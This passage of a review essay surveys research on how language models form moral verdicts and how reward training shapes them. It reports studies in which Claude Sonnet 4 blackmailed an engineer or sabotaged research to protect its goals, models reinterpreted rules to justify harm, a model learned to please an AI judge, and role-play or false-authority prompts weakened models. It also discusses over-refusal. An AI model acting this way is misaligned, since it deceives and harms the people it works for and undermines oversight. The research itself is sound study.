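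This resembles the expected effect of planning, since the ratings rose only where a habit of refusing should be strongest. To find out whether the groups were responding more to outcomes, Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire developed by Gawronski and others. It varies whether acting has better or worse overall results than not acting, and separately varies whether a moral norm forbids the act. Researchers can then distinguish a greater response to consequences from a weaker response to norms or a general preference for acting.

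An earlier study with this questionnaire found that human groups were more utilitarian only because they responded more to consequences. The models' results were more mixed. With all six combined, the only significant change was that groups became more favourable to acts that had the best results and broke no norm. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when this gave the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall results. Deliberation made Llama accept more decisions without helping it distinguish between them, so it is closer to model A in the invented example than to model B.

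### Making the consequences explicit

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) comes closest to testing sensitivity directly. Sauter and Schirmer took dilemmas in which a model can break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote versions with one added element. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with family members. Most of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule in all three kinds of version.

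Sauter and Schirmer repeated the test on two models with reasoning switched on. The table shows how much each addition raised the rate of rule-breaking, in percentage points.

| Added element | GPT-5.1, immediate | GPT-5.1, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, immediate | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Suffering | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Family | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

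With reasoning, GPT-5.1 changed in the predicted direction. It responded slightly more to consequences and slightly less to suffering and family ties, but no change was larger than 1.5 points. Qwen responded less to everything, with the biggest drop in its response to consequences.

Reasoning reduced the effect of spelling out the consequences, mostly by making Qwen about 5 points less likely to break the rule when they were explicit. In the original dilemmas, reasoning made Qwen only 0.3 points more likely to break the rule. That increase should have been larger if Qwen's reasoning had already worked out the benefits in those dilemmas, so the small increase is evidence against explaining the failed prediction that way.

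This evidence against the prediction isn't decisive, because the added sentences made the outcome more noticeable without changing it. A better experiment would vary how many people the act saves and ask the same model about each version with and without reasoning, using new dilemmas so that the model couldn't recall a familiar answer. The account would gain support if reasoning widened the gap between the model's verdicts on the high-benefit and low-benefit versions, whatever it did to the average verdict.

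### Reciting rules that training rewarded

A model can fill its reasoning with rules that earned reward in training, and those rules can then determine the verdict. So even if reasoning changes the verdict a lot, that doesn't prove the model planned.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning before answering may change a model's verdict. The main experiment used scenarios in which breaking a norm is tempting. In one, a hospital administrator can falsify waiting times to win a bonus that will save three jobs. Reblitz-Richardson told two small open models either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation at similar length. Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of choosing the forbidden option by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 8 points in OLMo-3-7B.

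Either planning or rule-following could produce this result, because the forbidden option was usually also the more harmful one. When OLMo answered without reasoning, adding one sentence that named the norm had about a third of the effect that reasoning had.

Reblitz-Richardson then used Claude and GPT to write scenarios in which following the rule does the harm, and kept 264 of them. A written procedure requires approval before the agent can act, and someone who isn't present will suffer a loss if the agent waits. The agent can openly break the rule and prevent the loss, follow the rule, or contact the approver, which keeps to the rule but takes too long. If reasoning made models attend to outcomes, they should break the rule more often. All three models that Reblitz-Richardson tested broke it less often:

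- OLMo became 8 points less likely to break the rule, the same effect as when the rule protected people.
- Llama became 5 points less likely to break it, and mostly contacted the approver instead.
- GPT-OSS-20B prevented the loss in 54 percent of scenarios when it answered at once and in 25 percent after reasoning.

A planner could have a good reason to wait for approval, since agents who skip it whenever they feel confident will sometimes be wrong. The experiment also used only one kind of rule and fairly small models. Still, it shows that reasoning can move a model away from the option that prevents the harm described in the prompt. Reflection doesn't reliably make people give more weight to outcomes either. In three experiments described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms every time,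 but to consequences only once.

Other results suggest that training teaches models to favour certain rules and ways of talking about them. In *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about harm, nearly all models put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm unless the prompt told them otherwise. The researchers think that ordinary safety training is enough to make models avoid direct harm, whereas reducing total harm requires comparisons that models make inconsistently. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after training on human preferences between responses. After training, three gave more deontological reasons, but all four chose to save more people.

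*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always used the language of the highest stages in a standard scheme of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. Some models made choices that didn't fit this language. The researchers suspect that alignment training taught the models to sound morally mature, but their evidence is correlational.

### Justifying an answer that is already fixed

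A model may also write reasons for a verdict it would have given anyway. In all five models Madur tested, reasoning changed the framework the model named more often than it changed the verdict. For Claude and Gemini, the framework changed about ten times as often as the verdict. One would expect this if reasoning often supplied a new justification for the same answer, though the framework also had more room to vary, since there were six frameworks and only two verdicts.

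Ding and colleagues found that a model's explanation contradicted its choice in 8 percent of responses under the neutral prompt, and in 14 percent when the prompt told it to reason as a deontologist. Under the deontologist prompt, for example, a model might state that one must never harm innocent people and still choose to pull the lever. Ding and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation, so these contradictions are better evidence about explanations than about reasoning that comes before the answer.

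Reasoning seems to be more informative when it comes before the decision. In Samway and colleagues' study, the reasons models gave beforehand were better predictors of how many people they saved than the reasons they gave afterwards. But a model that had settled on saving the larger group before writing anything could also mention the number of lives before stating its decision.

Researchers could edit the written reasoning to test whether it affects the verdict. For example, they could let a model reason about an act that saves fifty people, change "fifty" to "two" throughout the reasoning and the prompt, and then let it answer. They could compare this with removing the reasoning and changing the number in the prompt. If the verdict changed by the same amount both times, the reasoning would have added nothing to the model's response to the outcome.

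Recent models can solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even an immediate answer may involve planning. If a model has already compared the outcomes internally, writing out the comparison may not change its verdict. A small difference between fast and reasoned answers could therefore mean that the model plans in both cases or in neither. To tell these apart, researchers need to check how much the fast answers change with the number of people saved.

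## Rewarding acts, outcomes and reasons in training

If reward shapes a model's moral verdicts, developers should be able to change the verdicts by rewarding something else. According to the fifth prediction, the change should stay close to the trained cases if the model has learned about a type of act, and extend to unfamiliar dilemmas if it has learned a way of deciding. Developers can reward the act a model chooses, the act's outcome, or the reasons the model gives, but this choice doesn't determine what the model learns. For example, if one act always has the best outcome in training, rewarding good outcomes also rewards that act every time.

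### Penalising acts

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment of this kind, used agents that play text adventure games. It included 25 games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and scores points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading the games' source code, labelling morally significant events and rating their severity from 1 to 3. When experts played, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that learned only from points would learn some immoral habits.

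The agent learned action values by Q-learning. To restrain it, the researchers added a language model trained to recognise everyday wrongs, which read a short sentence such as "I steal the lamp". The agent then chose using adjusted values:

Q′(c,a) = Q(c,a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the situation, a is the action and f(a) is the language model's score for how immoral the action is. The last term is 1 if that score is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which was large enough to effectively ban such actions. They also tried training the agent with 0.5 subtracted from the reward after each immoral action. The table gives the total severity of harmful acts towards others per game, and the share of the available points the agent earned.

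| | Severity of harm | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty on the reward, language model's labels | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty on the value, language model's labels | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on the reward, correct labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on the value, correct labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

An agent with the penalty on its values behaves much like a person with a very negative stored value for an act. But it did not have to learn the aversion by doing harm first, so the penalty is closer to an inborn aversion or a rule. The penalty on the reward worked less well, but the comparison is uneven, because an agent still gains overall from a theft that earns it more than half a point. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that penalizing the reward has the advantage that the reward arrives after the act, so it can reflect what the act did.

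The ban could only be as accurate as the labels from the language model, which judged each act without its circumstances and scored 63.4 percent on a hard test of moral judgement. The ban seemed to barely reduce the agents' points, but they completed less than 4 percent of the games. Experts who finished the games had a severity score of 14.12, although their routes included few unnecessary immoral acts. The ban would therefore affect a more capable agent much more often.

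### A rule and a total in the same game

To compare a reward for acts with a reward for outcomes, researchers need to train the same model on the same task. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a version of Gemma 2 that has only 2 billion parameters. It played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with these points for the model and the other player:

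| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns the model one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt listed the points and each player's last move, and it called the moves "action1" and "action2" without naming the game. In the main experiments, the opponent copied the model's move from the previous round.

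One copy of the model received a deontological reward for its acts, and another received a utilitarian reward for the outcome:

R_act = −3 if the model defects after the other player cooperated, and 0 otherwise

R_outcome = the model's points + the other player's points

Training used PPO, and both rewards worked. The first copy almost entirely stopped defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and the second learned to cooperate. A copy rewarded only for its own points learned to defect.

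Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new labels for the moves and an opponent who played at random. In one of these games, each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 point if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. If the opponent is equally likely to make either move, cooperating produces an average joint total of 1 point per round and defecting produces 4. The model trained on joint totals nearly always cooperated anyway.

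Rewarding outcomes had produced something very like a habit, because cooperating in the training game adds 2 points to the joint total whatever the other player does. The rules "cooperate" and "choose whatever gives the largest total" therefore led to the same choices in training. To teach the second rule, developers would also need training games in which cooperating makes the total smaller. The model's behaviour also changed in new games, as one would expect if it had learned a strategy, but it carried over the act of cooperating rather than the goal of maximising the total.

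The model trained on the rule almost never broke it in any of the games, so it seemed to generalise better, but its test was easier. What the rule requires depends only on the other player's last move, so it doesn't change with the payoffs. The model trained on totals kept the rule equally well, since a player who always cooperates can't break it.

The models may have learned something narrower than "cooperate." When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models kept choosing the label they had learned, so the selfish model looked cooperative and the others looked selfish. The researchers also tested the models on prompts with new labels and no payoffs, and they acknowledge that a model may have answered these by picking the lower-numbered label. The same tendency could explain some of the transfer between games.

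A reward for acts is also easier to apply outside games, because this rule requires only a record of one previous move. To calculate the joint total, developers have to know how everyone fared.

### A planner that teaches a habit

When developers can't observe the real consequences of a response, they can simulate them. In *RLHS*, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper who wanted, for example, a television with a particular resolution. The shopper decided what to buy, learned from another language model whether the product met the requirement, and only then gave the rating used in training.

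Here planning is used to train a habit, as in Dyna. The simulation runs only in training, and the chatbot can later advise a real customer without it. If the account of habit is right, the advice should be good when a request resembles the simulated ones and worse when the same advice would have different results than it did in the simulation.

The researchers tested the trained chatbots on 200 people and compared them with chatbots trained on ratings the simulated shopper gave right after the conversation.

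| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating once they knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness was −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, so a chatbot trained on immediate ratings could not have learned to give the better advice.

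The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Someone who rates a chatbot before seeing the outcome has to predict it partly from what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can get a better rating by exaggerating. If the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims, exaggerating doesn't raise the rating, even when the simulator makes mistakes.

This method would be harder to apply to moral advice, for two reasons. In the shopping task, a table of product features determined whether a purchase was good, but no such table exists for outcomes like whether a friend will forgive a lie. A simulator also has to start from the user's description of the situation. If the user falsely says that breaking into a house will save a child, the simulated break-in will save the child, and training will reward advice to break in.

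### Rewarding the reasons

Rewarding reasoning might avoid the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, where the right act and the right reason for it always earned the same points. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to decide like a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist. Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled the choice that each theory favours in 680 ambiguous dilemmas. The model earned 3 points for choosing the option its target theory favoured and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It earned another 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

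A correct choice without any of these words was worth 3 points and a wrong choice with many of them was worth only 1, so the model couldn't make up for a wrong choice with the right vocabulary. The researchers trained the model on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. The scores for the three theories add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96, and deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics training did not raise the virtue ethics score, which was already 0.59.

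This looks like strategy-level learning, because the test dilemmas were new. But the scale passes the raw scores through a softmax function, which exaggerates differences. With a temperature of 0.1, for example, raw scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. An and Du also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas during training, and the deontological model got worse after its peak.

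A simpler habit, preferring the second option, could explain part of the utilitarian result. In the dataset, the first option was the deontological choice about 75 percent of the time and the utilitarian choice about 59 percent of the time. When the two theories disagreed, the utilitarian choice was therefore more often the second option. The experiment also had no version that rewarded the choice alone, so it can't show whether the reward for vocabulary helped.

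Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewards for acts and for reasoning more directly. The models played the prisoner's dilemma for one of these rewards:

R = R_game + 0.5 R_act  or  R = R_game + 0.5 R_reasoning

R_game is the model's own points, and R_act depends on whether the model follows a moral rule like the one Tennant and colleagues used. For R_reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's explanation from 0 to 4, based partly on whether the reasoning supported the move. Afterwards, the models faced moral dilemmas in which some prompts told them to set morality aside, for instance by giving them a ruthless role or citing a false authority. The table shows how unethical a 27-billion-parameter model's choices were in 205 dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is best.

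| Training | Ordinary prompts | Average increase under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Reward for acts | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

All three models were trained with such prompts in a quarter of their episodes, so practice alone doesn't explain why two of them resisted. Training in a game with two moves also changed what the models did in dilemmas about medicine or corruption, and a habit tied to one kind of act should not affect such different situations. The models were still vulnerable to prompts that told them to play a named fictional character.

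The reward for acts is puzzling, however. The original model already cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds, so the act reward distinguished only 10 of 3,040 responses from the rest. A stored value that builds up through repeated reward would hardly have changed. Singh suggests that even very rare rewards can push a model in a useful direction, but did not test equally rare rewards unrelated to morality.

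Both kinds of moral training made the models better at resisting bad instructions, but lowered their accuracy on a standard test of everyday moral judgement from 78 percent to about 67 percent. The reward for reasoning may also have taught the model to write whatever the judge would score highly, and nobody had compared the judge's scores with human judgements. The judge gave nearly every response from a much smaller model the same score, and Singh thinks this model learned to talk about ethics without acting on it.

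### When better arguments don't bring better judgements

Scoring the quality of arguments is attractive for moral questions because nobody has to decide which verdict is correct. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) formalised 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each formalised dilemma. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments, in both orders, and the winners earned reward.

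| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |

The order of the options is irrelevant, so the model made fewer errors once its answers depended less on that order. But a model that gives the same wrong answer in both orders also counts as consistent. The improvement also didn't extend to every task in which order is irrelevant. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent before training.

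Training mainly changed the model's tone. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, and the share of indirect, hedged advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict starts from the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's. They haven't tested this directly, but another of their results fits it. Adding four example answers to the original model's prompt, without any training, made it even more consistent and raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29 percent.

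De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version once, and the fall in accuracy was small. The result is still a problem for developers who hope that a good argument will lead to a good verdict. The reward encouraged the model to argue for whichever theory it had been assigned and did not penalise false premises.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Developers can also show a model good reasons instead of scoring the reasons it produces. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional office scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research to protect its own goals. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had a very similar opportunity to do harm and didn't take it.

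Training on examples of the assistant resisting temptation reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In a third dataset, users rather than the assistant faced the ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on this dataset matched the best result from a dataset 28 times as large.

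These experiments mostly used imitation, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts with reward. On a habit account, examples of the right act should work well in nearly identical cases, so the fall to 15 percent is surprisingly small. With the third dataset, learning to give good advice also changed what the model itself did, which eases the earlier worry that a model might learn to condemn an act without becoming less likely to carry it out.

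The reasons may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions that produced them could also have made the examples more careful in other ways. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of harmful behaviour rose to 19 percent. The unrevised answers also gave advice, so the quality of the examples clearly matters, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from better reasons rather than better answers in general.

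Anthropic sets out these principles in a document it calls a constitution. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company had replaced it with a version intended to teach Claude how to think and not just what to do. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

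Such documents can affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to have the same preferences between cheeses. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples were the same, so the explanations must have determined how the models generalised.

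Li and colleagues used the same method on harmful behaviour in office scenarios. They compared it with training based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of harmful behaviour was 68 percent before training, 48 percent after the comparison training, and 5 percent after training on explanatory documents and examples. But in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the comparison training worked about as well as their method with enough examples.

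They also tested whether rules need explanations. All the models learned the same five rules, but some also read the reasons for them, and others read more detailed subrules. The table shows how often the models reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

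A model can therefore still argue its way around the wording of a written prohibition, even one with no exceptions. Explaining a rule also carries a risk, because a user can argue that the reason for it doesn't apply today. The office scenarios gave the models an incentive to protect themselves or their goals, which is a different kind of pressure from a persuasive user.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

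OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues described for GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models to comply or refuse based mainly on the request. This is close to storing a value for a type of request, and it leads to over-refusal. Graders now assess what the answer would do, so a model can give a partial answer to the same question. For example, either a nurse or a poisoner might ask how a poison affects the body. An answer about symptoms and first aid helps the nurse and gives the poisoner very little.

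The strongest objection is that a model can still only predict the effect of an answer. Someone could split a dangerous project into twenty questions whose answers each make little difference alone. A rule against helping with that type of project might catch what twenty separate predictions miss, provided the model recognised the project. But the old approach also relied on predictions, because a model that refuses a type of request treats everyone who makes it as equally dangerous.

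### Training on pairs of cases

Tennant and colleagues' result suggests that developers should train models on cases in which the usual act does not lead to the best outcome. They could write dilemmas in pairs. In an outcome pair, changing one fact reverses the right verdict. For example, an alarm will save five people in one version and nobody in the other. In a wording pair, the facts stay the same, but the options swap places or the user seems to favour a different answer. The model earns reward for an outcome pair only if both verdicts are right, and for a wording pair only if the two verdicts agree.

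The table shows how often some simple strategies would earn the reward, assuming the user's apparent preference stays the same within each outcome pair and reverses within each wording pair.

| Strategy | Outcome pairs | Wording pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject the act | 0% | 100% |
| Answer at random | 25% | 50% |
| Agree with the user | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the stated outcome | 100% | 100% |

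Neither kind of pair is enough alone. Wording pairs reward a model that gives the same verdict to everything, and outcome pairs could reward one that reverses its verdict whenever a number in the prompt changes. Researchers often don't check whether verdicts are consistent. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. All but one scored verdicts, but only 41 percent checked for consistency across similar cases or repeated questions.

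The best argument against training on pairs is that someone has to decide which changes matter. If developers treat "he dies as a means" and "he dies as a side effect" as two wordings of one case, they train the model to reject the doctrine of double effect. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree too much for most moral questions to have a single correct answer. Developers could limit outcome pairs to changes that settle the case under every major moral theory, as Libert and colleagues did in their tests, but this would teach the model little about hard cases.

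A model might also learn to recognise the pairs. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in their tests lowered the measured rate of harm without improving behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of pair out of training, for example by training on medical and financial dilemmas and testing on dilemmas about friendship.

### Rewarding the verdict without rewarding persuasion

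Developers could reward the two verdicts in a pair and leave the argument unscored. This would encourage the model to take account of outcomes without giving it extra reward for sounding certain. Developers would also not need a judge that can tell a sound moral argument from a confident one.

But a reward that ignores reasons can't detect a right answer reached for a wrong reason, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. The written reasoning may also become less informative. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied the training update directly only to the model's visible answers, not to its private reasoning, and afterwards the two shared 35 percent less vocabulary. That would make it harder to check one against the other, though it doesn't prove that the answers misreported the reasoning.

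The results from Anthropic suggest a compromise: developers could fine-tune the model on carefully written reasons and later reward only its verdicts on pairs. The model would then learn by imitating explanations after the developer has checked which verdict each one supports, rather than by competing to write the most convincing one. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on moral dilemmas, and a model could still learn to copy the explanations without using them.

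### The case for and against fixed prohibitions

Case-by-case judgement is most dangerous when a mistake is very costly and the person asking can supply false facts. Rules help people when their predictions are unreliable, but with a language model, users can also search for the errors. Once someone finds a story that persuades the model, anyone can use it on every copy.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help that it normally refuses, each claiming an emergency. In 990 cases the emergency is real and helping does 1 unit of good. The other ten people are lying, and helping each of them does 200 units of harm. A model that believes everyone does 990 units of good and 2,000 of harm, so refusing everyone is better. If the model can identify a share d of the liars without turning away anyone honest, the net effect of judging each case is

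990 − 2,000(1 − d)

which is positive only if d is above about 0.5. If word then spreads and 50 of the 1,000 are lying, the model has to identify more than 90 percent of them. A fixed refusal gives people no reason to invent emergencies in the first place.

The experiments confirm this weakness. False authorities and invented roles made Singh's untrained model behave much worse, and training on good arguments made the model in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' study more willing to accept what users told it. Prohibitions on acts also have a logical advantage over duties to prevent harm, because a model can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, while two duties to help can conflict.

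The best case against prohibitions starts with the same example. If each lie did 50 units of harm instead of 200, believing everyone would do 490 units more good than harm, and a fixed refusal would lose that benefit. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, where waiting for approval caused a loss, reasoning made models more likely to obey the rule and let the loss happen.

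A prohibition is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, honest users rarely need the forbidden help, and the model can't check what users say. Few everyday moral questions meet these conditions, and on most of them a model that refuses to consider the circumstances will make the same kind of mistake as the rat that keeps pressing the lever.

Developers still have to enforce a justified prohibition, and reward training can only make the prohibited act less likely. In the softmax formula, a penalty of 10 leaves an otherwise equally attractive act with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a sufficiently good promised outcome could cancel the penalty, as in Crockett's account. A separate program that blocks the act avoids this, but Hendrycks and colleagues' agents did far more harm when the program's labels were unreliable. Their program evaluated only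 the act and not the circumstances, so a false claim of an emergency would not get past such a check, but the check could not make an exception for a real emergency either.
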